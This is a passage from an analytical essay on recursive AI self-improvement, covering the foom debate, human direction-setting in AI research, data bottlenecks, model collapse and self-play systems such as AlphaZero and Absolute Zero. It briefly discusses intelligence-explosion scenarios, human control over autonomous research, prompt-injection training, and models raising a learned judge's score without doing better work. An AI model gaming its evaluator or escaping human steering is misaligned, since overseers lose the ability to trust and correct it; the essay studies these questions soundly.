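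Work by the psychologist Cecilia Heyes supports part of this. She argued in 2019 that imitation, language and the ability to work out what others are thinking are products of cultural evolution. Children build these "cognitive gadgets" with general learning mechanisms and information from the people around them. If so, a child raised without a culture would lack even some of the tools for acquiring one. But human societies developed the gadgets without an outside teacher. Heyes's theory is therefore a much stronger objection to the claim that a single brain can do everything than to the claim that a population can do it alone.

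In response, Byrnes revised his claim that a correct simulation of the cortex *would* do what people do. He now wrote that researchers *could* turn a correct theory into such a simulation, given a suitable training environment and much else. He still thought the environment would be easy to provide, and gave the example of a simulated space with blocks to stack and free two-way access to the whole internet, especially YouTube. That may well be enough to train a very capable AI, but the AI would not be isolated.

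His better answer is Nicaraguan Sign Language. Until the late 1970s, most deaf children in Nicaragua grew up apart from one another. Then new schools in Managua brought hundreds of them together. The teachers tried to teach them spoken Spanish, with little success. Meanwhile, the children created their own sign language without being shown how, and younger pupils made it more systematic, all within years rather than millennia.

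The case also supports the critics. Deaf children who stayed at home with hearing families invented gestures too, but these did not grow into a full language. Their brains were no different, so the schools made the difference by bringing deaf children together. All the children had also inherited brains that evolved among people who talked. Nicaragua is good evidence that a group can do without a teacher if its members are already well suited to learning from each other.

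### What a data centre lacks

Early humans had one another, a physical world and natural selection. An AI in a data centre can talk to copies of itself, which is useful if they differ enough. The data centre is also a small physical world, where the AI can run real experiments on software, including versions of itself, but can't find out how an unfamiliar plant affects the liver. Isolation therefore hinders an AI least in AI research, which is the work that recursive self-improvement requires.

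Natural selection is harder to replace. Over hundreds of millions of years it produced the brain and the hunger, curiosity and interest in other people that determine what we bother to learn. It also tested beliefs that nobody had thought to test, because people died when they were badly wrong about which berries were safe to eat or whether sea ice would hold them. In a data centre, developers have to choose the learning algorithm and the rewards. A mistaken belief doesn't harm the AI unless the belief fails a test somebody has built or happens to make a program crash.

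In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) rejects the comparison with evolution for a different reason. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns dies with it, and the next generation inherits only a slight change in the balance of traits. Humans advanced much faster once culture let them keep what they had learned. AI developers already pass learning on through data and copied weights, so Pope sees no reason to expect the same jump again. Byrnes answers that progress also requires discarding bad ideas. People can drop beliefs that they notice make no sense, and a healthy science removes errors from its textbooks, but the models available in January 2025 had no way to make such corrections last.

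Human history is also a poor guide to how long the process would take, because it is compatible with both 3,000 years and less than six months. Suppose a data centre ran a million AIs that each thought a thousand times faster than a person, together doing a billion years of thinking every year. Roughly 100 billion people have ever lived. If they averaged 30 years each, they lived three trillion years in total, which the data centre would need 3,000 years to match. But most of those people spent their time getting food. The world now has about nine million full-time researchers, and the data centre would match fifty years of their work in less than six months.

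### What thinking earns when it is reinvested

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to turn the question of how fast an AI could improve itself into one that evidence could answer. An AI can use its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, which then let it do more thinking. He identified the key issue as the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more thinking the AI gains each time it does this.

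A toy model shows how much depends on this. Let I be the system's intelligence, starting at 1, and suppose that it grows at the rate

dI/dt = Iᵖ,

where p describes the returns. If p = ½, then I = (1 + t/2)², which keeps rising but never explodes. If p = 1, growth is exponential, I = eᵗ. If p = 2, then I = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. At t = 0.1 the three curves are within 1% of each other, at about 1.1. At t = 0.9 they stand at 2.1, 2.5 and 10. Early measurements could therefore fit all three, although only one leads to an explosion in the strict sense.

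Yudkowsky wanted people on each side to write down their curves and say which alternatives they thought history had already ruled out. MIRI's announcement of the paper lists some of the evidence people had used, including the evolution of early humans, the progress of chess programs, and Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Human brains are roughly three times the size of a chimpanzee's and use a lot of energy. Yudkowsky argued that natural selection would not have kept favoring larger brains if the returns had been falling steeply. This is reasonable evidence about brains that were already surrounded by other brains, food and danger, but weaker evidence about an isolated computer.

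Moore's law is harder to interpret, because the engineers who kept it going did not get faster. In a 1996 essay, Yudkowsky imagined that they did. If computers double in speed after every two years of work, and the workers run on those computers, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, and so on, so all the doublings fit into four years. But each doubling requires new chips made in factories, and a sealed AI can't buy hardware, so it can only improve its algorithms. An explosion in isolation therefore depends on the returns to improving algorithms on a fixed set of machines, which could run out even if the returns to improving hardware and algorithms together did not.

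Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky put too much weight on self-improvement. He argues that by the time an AI is good enough at AI research to improve itself, the decisive step has already happened, because the same competence would work in every other field. If he is right, this mostly removes Chalmers's worry that an AI could get better at building machines without gaining other abilities. But Byrnes's argument depends on intelligence having a simple core, and the evidence for that so far is the brain.

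### One project against the rest of the economy

An isolated AI also has to compete with everyone who isn't isolated. This was the main subject of a debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky, which began on a blog in late 2008 and continued in person in 2011. Both took very advanced AI seriously, but they disagreed about whether one project could get far ahead of the rest of the world.

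Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which would improve the tools it used to improve its tools, keep them to itself, and eventually take over much of the economy. He asked whether an investor should believe the business plan. Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, had tried something like it in the 1960s, when he built computer tools to make his own team better at building computer tools. The tools were impressive, and the rest of the world eventually adopted versions of them, but the team did not pull far ahead of others. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's work was not recursive enough, because better tools did not change the brains of the people using them.

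This came from a disagreement about what intelligence is made of. Hanson thought that it is mostly content, a huge stock of knowledge, methods and small improvements spread across many minds and firms. He argued that no single team could produce all of it, so AI projects would do best by trading and copying, and each project's advances would soon help the others. In his view, futurists who imagine space colonies or self-sufficient machines generally underestimate how much the parts of a modern economy depend on one another. Yudkowsky gave more weight to architecture, the basic design of a mind. He argued that a mind with the right design could pick up content quickly, whereas a chimpanzee can't acquire human knowledge however much of it is available. He also doubted that AIs of different designs could easily trade parts of their minds.

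Language models partly support both views. They needed an enormous amount of content, as Hanson would have expected, and several companies have built them without any one leaving the others far behind. But a fairly simple design absorbed much of that content just by training on text, so a single system can now learn much of what millions of people have written down. Other useful content is never written down, such as how to run a particular chip factory, or goes out of date quickly, such as prices and what customers want. Hanson's argument is therefore strongest against a fully isolated project, which gives up trade. A secretive company that still buys chips and reads everyone else's papers is in a much better position.

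A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argues that a lone breakthrough would also have competition, because before anyone has the complete new algorithm, somebody will have a weaker version and will run it on a very large cluster or combine it with language models. Such a system would already be automating large parts of AI research more than a year before a gaming card could train a superintelligence. Another commenter adds that evolution works by small steps, so the brain's algorithm probably consists of many separately useful parts.

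Byrnes replies that the early versions won't do anything that language models can't, and that adding imitation would hold them back, much as Alice would learn less if she automatically repeated whatever Bob said. A third commenter supports him by pointing out that engineers developed the steam engine gradually, but someone who copies a finished engine piece by piece may find that it doesn't run until the last piece is in place. This shows that a sudden jump is possible but not that it is likely, because researchers with a half-working design usually look for ways to use it.

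### Alone, but not starting from nothing

The best argument for an isolated AI is that one model can absorb so much of the written record. That record contains humanity's open problems, standards of proof, taste in explanations, and many complaints about what is wrong with the world. A model trained on it can therefore identify goals people care about, such as curing Alzheimer's disease, without having to ask them.

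We can call this the argument from inheritance. It works for the language models that Byrnes exempts and answers much of the argument from standards, but it has limits even on the first day. The record overrepresents people who write, and it contains many more finished results than abandoned attempts. It also mixes good taste with bad, so a system that merely predicted what a typical author would find interesting might choose dull problems.

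How long inherited research problems would stay relevant depends partly on the subject. Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about the zeros of the zeta function in 1859, and mathematicians still want a proof. In machine translation, much of the research agenda in 2012 was about how to combine translated phrases, and neural networks made most of that work obsolete within about five years.

How long the AI's inherited tastes stay up to date also depends on whether we count calendar time or the AI's thinking time. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a person does a century of thinking in about five weeks. Human wishes barely change in five weeks, so by calendar time its inheritance would still be up to date. But after a century of work, it might have settled or discarded most of its original questions and be choosing among new ones that no human author ever considered. It would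 then have to apply its inherited tastes to things very unlike anything in the record. If those tastes stayed fixed, they might give poor guidance. If they developed as Byrnes says discernment does, they might become better suited to the AI's purposes and less like ours.

Nobody has measured how quickly an AI's copy of human judgement falls behind people's, or how quickly its judgement shifts when it makes the discoveries itself. Researchers could test the first by training a model only on text from before 1950, asking it which scientific questions were most worth pursuing, and comparing its choices with what scientists came to value in 1960, 1980 and 2000. To test the second, they would have to let a system work alone for a long time and then look at what it had chosen to do.

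## The view that people remain the scarce input

Some people who study AI expect it to do most of the work of improving itself, but think people will keep supplying something scarce that machines are slow to replace. Most of them have in mind a laboratory rather than a sealed AI, where machines do nearly everything but progress still depends on the few things people do. They disagree about whether those things are choosing problems, finding new ideas together with AIs, supplying knowledge that only experts and users have, or managing the research. Better models could make some of these contributions unnecessary, but people might have to keep making others no matter how capable the models became.

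### Choosing what to work on

Direction-setting means choosing which problems are worth working on and what would count as solving them. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), this is the main thing people still contribute at the company, which makes the AI model Claude. Junior employees there get a specific task, such as fixing a broken button. More experienced employees get a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down, and the most senior decide which problems to work on. Claude can now do much of the work at the first two levels, but Anthropic thinks it is still far behind people in choosing goals.

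In April 2026, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Scores ran from 0%, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100%, the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents designed their own experiments, shared their findings and reached 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, which Anthropic says was "the only meaningful role a human played". But the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, so even a very high score was only a rough guide to what people wanted from the research.

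Anthropic also tested how well models choose the next step in an investigation, which is a much smaller decision than whether to start one. It deliberately picked 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a detour and could have chosen better, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each suggestion with the researcher's. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had made a strong move, the models won only about 20% of the time.

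Anthropic does not claim that people will keep this advantage. Models once failed to explain jokes or solve linguistic riddles and then became good at both, and their "research taste" might improve too. This is plausible, but taste is harder to practise. A person can tell at once whether an explanation of a joke makes sense, whereas it may take years to find out whether a research program was worthwhile. This is less of a problem in AI research than in most sciences, because a machine can run thousands of small experiments and learn which hunches were right.

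Another reply is that progress needs less research taste than people think. Anthropic points out that ideas like the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, Dean Ball says he thinks models are often poor at coming up with interesting hypotheses and research agendas, but asks whether they need to be good at it if one brilliant researcher can direct many automated juniors. These juniors might multiply a laboratory's yearly efficiency gains by ten, double them or increase them by only a fifth, depending on how much human researchers have overlooked.

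Predicting which experiment will work is a technical skill, and there is no obvious reason why a model couldn't learn it. Deciding what the research is for, however, depends on what people want. People may therefore always have a part in setting direction, but a few decisions a year might be enough to keep a very large number of machines busy.

### Improving together

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Meta researchers Weston and Foerster (2025) argue that laboratories should stop trying to remove people from AI research. They propose "co-improvement", in which people build the first system and then work with it on every later improvement, so that both become more capable. People and AIs would choose problems together, design tests and experiments, analyse errors and write up results. Developers would measure how well a model collaborates on research and train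 it to do better, much as they have done with coding.

They expect this to be faster than full automation because AI is not yet mature enough to improve itself alone, and because people and AIs are good at different things. They also think AI still needs major new ideas, and that these have usually combined a new method with new data. In 2012 the image-recognition network AlexNet learned from ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures. Later, Transformers learned from web text, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers taught models to reason. Each advance took researchers much work and many dead ends, so making researchers better at their work should bring the next one sooner.

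Co-improvement should also be safer, in their view, because people can see what is happening and steer it at each step. A fully autonomous system might pursue a definition of "solving AI" that leaves out what people need. If people learn as the AI improves, its results would also stay "learnable" for human observers, as Hughes and colleagues use the term, whereas a system working alone might soon produce results that people can't learn from.

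Weston and Foerster do not test whether collaboration is faster. Their history shows that people found the earlier ideas, but at the time only people could have found them. People's complementary strengths may not last. In the mid-2000s, people playing chess with the help of programs could still beat programs playing alone, but as the programs improved, people had less to add. A person with little to add can still slow the AI down, since it has to explain its work and wait for an answer.

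Weston and Foerster expect AI to outpace people in more and more areas, and expect successful co-improvement to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself. Their argument about speed therefore applies only for a time. Their argument about safety could still apply after that, but people would then be accepting slower progress in return for control. Weston and Foerster want people to remain a necessary part of all decision-making. This is a choice about how to organize the world, and it doesn't depend on machines needing human help.

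### What only experts and users know

An AI that is good at choosing problems may still lack the knowledge to solve them. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Reed, formerly of the research organization GovAI, argues that this lack of knowledge will slow an intelligence explosion. AI development depends on people who know how to run enormous computing clusters or make advanced chips, and much of what they know exists only in their heads. Reed thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, developers would need months of recordings to begin, would fail at their first attempt, and would then have to learn how to use this new kind of data. Delays like these could add several years to a takeoff.

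Peter McIntyre already sees a shortage of experts. His company, Trajectory Labs, builds simulated environments in which AI models practise tasks and earn rewards. Some of these environments train models to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material a model reads. To design the tasks, the company needs people who are very good at breaking into AI systems, and few are available to hire. McIntyre warns that anyone who tries to go too fast will "just produce slop".

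Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, expects AI to get past this limit quickly. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, with far less data than the self-driving company Waymo needed, which shows that much more efficient learning is possible. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person might need only a little human data in each new field. AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and Davidson expects the market to "find a way". Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, looked for bottlenecks at Anthropic and found no data shortage likely to slow the company in the next year, though METR was not confident about this.

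Reed answers that even a very efficient learner can't learn from data that nobody has collected. He is right, but the data needn't always come from people. An AI that worked in a chip factory could gain its own experience, and every copy could then use it. The AI would keep needing access to the factory, but it would need the human experts mainly until it had caught up with them.

Users are harder to replace. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert notes in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) that people do not always find a higher-scoring model more productive. Developers can simulate users, but the simulations would go out of date like any other copy of human standards. An AI that makes things for people will therefore always need some contact with them, though perhaps not much. An AI whose only goal is to build a better successor needs customers only for the money they bring in.

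### Friction inside the laboratory

Lambert bases his main argument on how research works. He accepts that models are already helping to build their successors, but expects "lossy self-improvement", in which so much effort is wasted that progress looks closer to linear than exponential.

Some of the waste comes from aiming at narrow targets. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try to speed up the training of a small chatbot. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* reports that within a week the agent had cut the training time from just over two hours to one hour and 39 minutes. Karpathy considered none of the changes particularly novel, but he had missed them all. The agent had only one number to improve, whereas Lambert says the best researchers balance many measures at once and get many ideas to work together. He remembers similar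 excitement about automated model design during his doctorate, between 2017 and 2022, but it never changed his job.

Adding agents also brings smaller and smaller gains. One researcher can usefully direct three or four agents, and some can direct 30 or 40, but Lambert doubts that many people could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks every day. Agents running similar models also tend to find similar solutions, and the same lack of variety would hold back a society of identical copies.

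Somebody also has to decide who gets the computers. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) says paying customers need the same machines that an AI would use for its experiments. Lambert doubts that any company would let an AI experiment alone on billions of dollars' worth of them. Ball thinks the office politics of dividing them up will be much harder to automate than coding. Lambert expects the politics never to go away, though he doesn't consider it a large obstacle.

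A reader of Lambert's essay asked whether the friction is permanent or "just today's bottleneck". According to Hindustan Times, a CSET report from January 2026 describes a scenario in which faster progress soon overcomes whatever was hard to automate at first. Anthropic's experience partly supports this scenario. As Claude wrote more code, human review became a bottleneck, and the company now uses an automated reviewer to read proposed changes. The reviewer helps, but it leaves a lot for people to do. In a test on past changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on Anthropic's Claude website.

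An AI could also assign tasks to other AIs. It would have the same difficulty finding enough good tasks, but a shortage of people would no longer be the cause. Human control over the computers could last much longer, because it depends on what the owners decide rather than on what the AI can do. But a company that thought its rivals were moving faster might give up some of that control.

### More output, worth less

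On this middle view, if people stepped back, machines would keep producing more code, experiments and papers, but each piece would be worth less on average, because the machines would choose poorer problems, repeat one another or improve scores that no longer meant much. By contrast, progress would eventually stop or drift according to the vacuum objection, while Byrnes thinks that the right kind of AI could keep it going.

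Machines can make a lot of progress even if the average value of each piece of work falls. Suppose they produce *n* times as much as before and the average value falls in proportion to *n*⁻ᵃ. The total value then grows as *n*¹⁻ᵃ. If *a* = ½, a hundred times the output is worth ten times as much. The extra output would add nothing only if *a* reached 1.

Some evidence from people working with AI fits this view. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who estimated changes in their speed and in the value of their work separately. The median reported change was 3x in speed but only 1.4–2x in value, according to *METR's latest AI survey says developers feel faster, but value is murkier* (2026). At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.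 Anthropic also has far more new ideas and tools than it can pursue.

Thomas Kwa (2026) nevertheless calculates from the extra code that coding agents alone have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher can get done, assuming each line is as good as before and no wordier. He says that others at METR disagree. A comment on Kwa's post gives the example of researchers who once spent half their time coding, and whose code still needs the same amount of other work per line. Even if coding took no time, they could only double their code, because the other work would fill the day. An eightfold increase means either that code needs less of this other work than it used to or that much of the new code is worth less. The middle view predicts the second, which Kwa's assumption about quality rules out.

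But people directed all this work, so it can't show what would happen without them. The average value of work also tends to fall when the work becomes easier, because people do the most important jobs first. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that an engineer estimated would have taken a person four years. Nobody had considered them urgent enough to do by hand, but they reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand.

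A better test would compare two groups of agents with the same computing power, one working on problems chosen by people and the other on problems it chose itself. A few years later, judges who didn't know which group had produced each result could rate the results' value. Researchers could also measure how much each group's work improved the next model. If the group given problems by people did better, repeating the test with stronger models would show whether its advantage was shrinking.

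## Whether a closed loop adds anything or runs down

A system that learns only from its own output might keep improving or run down. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann suggested that machines that build other machines could do either. Machines usually build things simpler than themselves, but living things have evolved into more complex ones. He proposed a critical size, below which each machine builds a simpler successor and above which machines can build more complex ones, a process he called "explosive". In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) suspect that language models face a similar threshold, and that a model could cross it only by simulating its own workings well enough to choose useful changes. Nobody can yet measure a model's complexity in von Neumann's sense, so this is still an analogy. We know more about the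 narrower questions of what a system can learn by calculation alone and what makes it forget.

### What calculation can add

The data-processing inequality, the theorem behind the argument from information, has a short proof. Let W again be a fact about the world, X everything the system knows at the start, and Y whatever it computes from X, with or without random numbers. Someone who already has X learns nothing more about W from Y, because the system made Y out of X. And X and Y together carry at least as much information about W as Y alone. So

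I(Y; W) ≤ I(X, Y; W) = I(X; W).

Suppose all that an isolated AI knows about a drug is that it helped 60 of 100 patients. The true rate could easily be anywhere from 50% to 70%, and no amount of thinking will narrow that range. The AI could simulate a million more patients, but it would have to assume a rate, such as 60%, and the results would only reflect that assumption. Anyone who mistook the simulated patients for real ones would wrongly conclude that they knew the rate to within a tenth of a percentage point. A trial with more real patients could narrow the range, because its results would not be computed from what the AI already knew.

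The rules of chess determine whether White can force a win, Black can, or each side can force at least a draw. They also determine the best move in every position, but nobody knows the answer for the opening position. Computers have worked out perfect play only for positions with very few pieces. They have got further with checkers. In 2007, after many years of computation, Jonathan Schaeffer's team announced that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, which they found without needing any new facts about the world.

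The inequality doesn't rule out such discoveries, because it measures information for an observer with unlimited computing power. That observer can work out the best chess move from the rules alone, so being told the move gives it no information, and both sides of the inequality are zero. The inequality also doesn't rule out discoveries in much of AI research, where an AI can run the experiments on its own computers. But a training method that works on stored data might still work badly in the world.

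*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of information for observers with limited computing power. Among the models an observer has enough computing power to run, the measure uses the one that gives the shortest total description of the data. That description consists of the model itself, of length S, and whatever the model fails to predict, of length H. The paper calls S the data's "epiplexity", the amount of structure this observer can learn from it. The unpredicted part looks like noise to the observer, even if a simple program produced it.

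Their examples include Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to a few simple rules. An observer with unlimited computing power needs only the rules. A limited observer does better by learning about the shapes that emerge, some of which travel across the grid in predictable ways. Such an observer can therefore learn more structure than the rules contain. A high S shows that a closed system can learn something, but Finzi and colleagues caution that it doesn't guarantee that the structure will help with any particular task.

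### How models forget

The best-known evidence that closed loops run down is model collapse, in which models degrade when trained on the output of earlier models. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) reports that rare things disappear first, and that the output later narrows until it barely resembles the original data.

The main cause is sampling. Suppose a rare word appears once in a million words of training text, and a model learns every word's frequency perfectly, then writes a million words of its own. There is about a 37% chance that the rare word isn't among them. If it isn't, it will be missing from the next model's training text, and no later model can bring it back. Errors also come from models that are too simple for their data, such as a single bell curve fitted to data with two humps, and from biases in training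 methods.

The same thing happens with numbers, and here we can calculate how fast:

1. Start with a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, whose variance is 1. Variance measures how spread out the numbers are.
2. Draw 100 numbers from it and fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes those 100 numbers most probable. Its mean is their average, and its variance is their average squared distance from that mean.
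3. Throw the old curve away, draw 100 numbers from the new one, and repeat.

The numbers lie a little closer to their own average than to the true one, so the fitted variance tends to be slightly too low. With *n* numbers, the expected variance is multiplied by (*n* − 1)/*n* in each generation. For *n* = 100, it falls by 1% per generation, to 37% of the original after 100 generations (0.99¹⁰⁰) and 0.7% after 500.

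Statisticians can remove this bias by dividing by 99 instead of 100, which keeps the expected variance level. But Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, show that individual runs still collapse. A gambler whose money rises or falls by half with equal probability breaks even on average, but one rise and one fall leave 75% of the stake. In the same way, a few runs with high variance keep the average level while the variance of a typical run shrinks. The 37% figure for the biased version is also an average, so it overstates what a typical run retains, which is only about 13% of its variance after 100 generations.

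Suresh and colleagues find that the time to collapse grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples, and that common words last much longer than rare ones. By their formula, a word that appears 100 times in the original text has at least a 63% chance of surviving 100 generations. These results assume the best case, in which each model fits its data almost perfectly.

Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text and had it write a replacement for that text. They then trained each new model on the previous one's replacement. Later generations got worse at predicting the original text. They tended to produce continuations to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, but they also produced some that it would never have written. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with church architecture, while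 the fifth generation's text mentioned something translated into more than 100 languages. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance declined only slightly.

The data-processing inequality explains why nothing inside such a loop repairs the damage. Each model gets information about the original data only through its predecessor's output, so that information can't increase from one model to the next. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) likewise attributes collapse mainly to a progressive loss of information about the real data.

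### Keeping the old data

An isolated AI can keep its original training data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained successive models in two ways, either replacing the previous training data with each model's output or adding the output to it. For small language models trained on children's stories, the error rose with each generation when the data was replaced, but stayed level or fell when the output was added. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment tested whether models lose what was in their first training data, not whether they drift away from what people write.

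The researchers also explained the difference in a simple case, where each model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data from the one before. Count the squared error that the first generation adds as 1. If new data always replace old data, every generation adds the same amount again, and the total, 1 + 1 + 1 + …, grows without limit. If the old data stay, the *i*-th batch makes up only 1/*i* of the pool, so its errors matter less. The total is then

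1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …,

which never exceeds 1.65. Simply generating more data does not work as well. If each generation discards the old data but writes *i* times as much as the first did, the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows slowly but has no upper limit.

Keeping the old data did not fully protect models that generated pictures of faces. They still got slowly worse, and details such as glasses faded from their output. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that keeping old data prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a finding that collapse persists even when training mixes real and synthetic data.

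Part of this disagreement is about what counts as collapse. In their mathematical work, Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the word only for an error that grows without limit. Zhang and colleagues describe a result in which even a tiny share of synthetic data is enough to cause collapse, but here the word means that more training data no longer improves the model. Both results can be correct, because a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse.

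*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) studies a more realistic mixture, in which each new batch contains both real data and model output and nobody knows which is which. It uses normal distributions and keeps all the old data. If a fixed share of each batch is real, however small, the estimates eventually converge on the truth, though this can take a very long time. Halving the squared error of the estimated mean takes about twice as much data when at least half of each batch is real. The paper's equations imply that it takes about 32 times as much when only 10% is real.

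An isolated AI would receive no new real data. In Turgeman and Tirer's model, its estimate of the mean would not converge on the true mean, but the expected squared error would never exceed twice its starting value. That limit is reassuring about how far the AI might decline, and the result fits the argument from information.

Passing data through generations of learners can even add order. According to *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks*, a mathematical model of simple neural networks predicts that learners who train on one another's output can settle on a stable, structured set of data. Similarly, the sign language of the children in Managua became more systematic as younger pupils learned it. Some of what gets lost is irregularity, and a language may be better without it. But the result is for very simple networks, and more regular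 data can be worse, as when a medical record loses its exceptions.

### Why self-play improves

In these experiments on collapse, nothing checks whether a model's output is any good before the next model learns from it. Adding a filter changes the outcome, as the earlier example of the normal distribution can show. If each number is an attempt at some task, with higher numbers better, and an evaluator keeps only the best 20% of a very large number of attempts, the average of those kept is 1.4 standard deviations above the average of all the attempts. A model fitted to them therefore starts from a higher level.

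If we repeat this, the average rises by less each round because the surviving attempts become more alike. Each round cuts the spread by more than half, and the average levels off about 2.6 standard deviations above where it began. About one in 230 of the original attempts was already that good. Selection has made that rare quality typical, but has left too little variety for further progress. If something restored the original spread before every round, the average would rise by another 1.4 standard deviations each time, without limit. So a closed loop needs a source of new variations as well as a way to select the good ones.

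AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, has both. It begins with a neural network that knows nothing about good play. For any position, the network guesses which moves are promising and who is likely to win. Training then repeats three steps:

1. **Search.** Before each move, the program explores possible continuations, using the network's guesses to decide which lines deserve the most attention. Because it looks ahead, the search usually finds a better move than the network would have picked on its own.
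2. **Play.** The program plays both sides of a game to the end, and the rules determine the result.
3. **Retraining.** The network adjusts its guesses about moves to match what the search preferred, and its guesses about winners to match how the games ended. The better network then guides the next round of searches.

Retraining turns slow calculation into quick judgement, so each new search starts from a better position than the last. The win condition is the evaluator, so if the network overrates a type of position, the program will tend to lose games from it, and training will correct the mistake. The program also chooses moves with some randomness, so it keeps trying lines it would otherwise ignore. Because it always plays against itself, its opponent is never far too weak or too strong.

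People gave AlphaZero the rules of chess, an exact simulation of the game, the win condition, the search method, the network design and the computers, and they decided that chess was worth playing. They did not supply any human games or judge any moves during training, yet AlphaZero became far stronger than any person. Its games also fascinated human players, though nothing in its training rewarded it for that. This refutes any version of the vacuum objection in which a closed loop can never produce anything new or interesting to people.

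The chess example does not refute the versions of the argument that concern science. A chess program can't be wrong about chess in the way that a simulation can be wrong about a disease, because the rules fully define the game. No program can do better than perfect play, and the goal never changes, so there is no need to reassess whether winning is still worthwhile.

### Problems that a system sets itself

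In chess, the opponent keeps making the problems harder. A system learning to program or do mathematics has no opponent, so something else must supply problems of the right difficulty. Absolute Zero, a 2025 system, uses a language model to set and solve coding problems. For each problem, the model has to predict what a program will output, find an input that leads to a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. The system runs the code to check that each problem makes sense and that the answers are correct.

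The model earns one reward for solving problems and another for setting them. It earns nothing for setting a problem that it always solves or never solves. Otherwise, the reward for setting a problem is one minus the model's success rate, so a problem that it solves one time in eight earns 0.875. This keeps the problems near the limit of what the model can do, much as AlphaZero's opponent improves along with it. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) argues for this using Finzi and colleagues' measure, on the grounds that data that are too simple contain little structure to learn and data that are too hard look like noise to the model.

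Like other "zero-data" systems, Absolute Zero starts from a base model, so it depends on people much more than AlphaZero does. The base model already knows a programming language and has seen many examples of what people use programs for. People also designed the three types of problem, the reward and the programming language, but they didn't supply the problems. The system is therefore good evidence that a model can set itself useful exercises, but we can't learn much from it about what a machine could do without human culture.

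Its reward also measures only difficulty. A pointless puzzle that the model solves one time in eight gets the same reward as an equally hard problem from real software. People judge the value of the exercises later, by testing whether the trained model does better on problems they care about.

Later work on self-play suggests that such loops are fragile. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which they collapse unless the designers both control which problems enter the training data and tie the reward to something outside the model. Models that set problems also tend to settle on a narrow range that earns the reward, which leaves the solver with less and less to learn. Models that only talk to each other drift towards the same few topics or styles, wherever the conversation began.

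Even with a reliable check, a loop can fail in the way Salvaggio's microphone comparison describes. In another study in the survey, a model trained on programming tasks with a pass-or-fail test first improved and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes to a success rate near zero. The test was sound, but repeated training had damaged the model.

### How far to trust the evaluator

Chen and colleagues rank evaluators by how reliable they are. Proof checkers and other formal verifiers come first, because they accept only results that follow from the stated rules. Tests that run a program or an experiment in software come second, and can miss faults nobody thought to test for. Learned judges, which are models that score other models' work, come third. A system may learn to raise its score from such a judge without doing better work. A model's confidence in its own answers comes last. The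 most reliable evaluators also cover the fewest tasks.

The survey's main finding is that self-improvement has been strongest where the evaluator ranks highest. In one experiment with an evaluator at the bottom of the ranking, models from three companies criticized and revised their own work for ten rounds without any outside check. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, and the models were mostly rewording what they already had. Adding a single outside check in the third round was enough to restart their progress.

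In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO could rewrite its own rules of thumb for solving problems. But Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* that it relied heavily on its user to interpret the results and remove rules that led nowhere.

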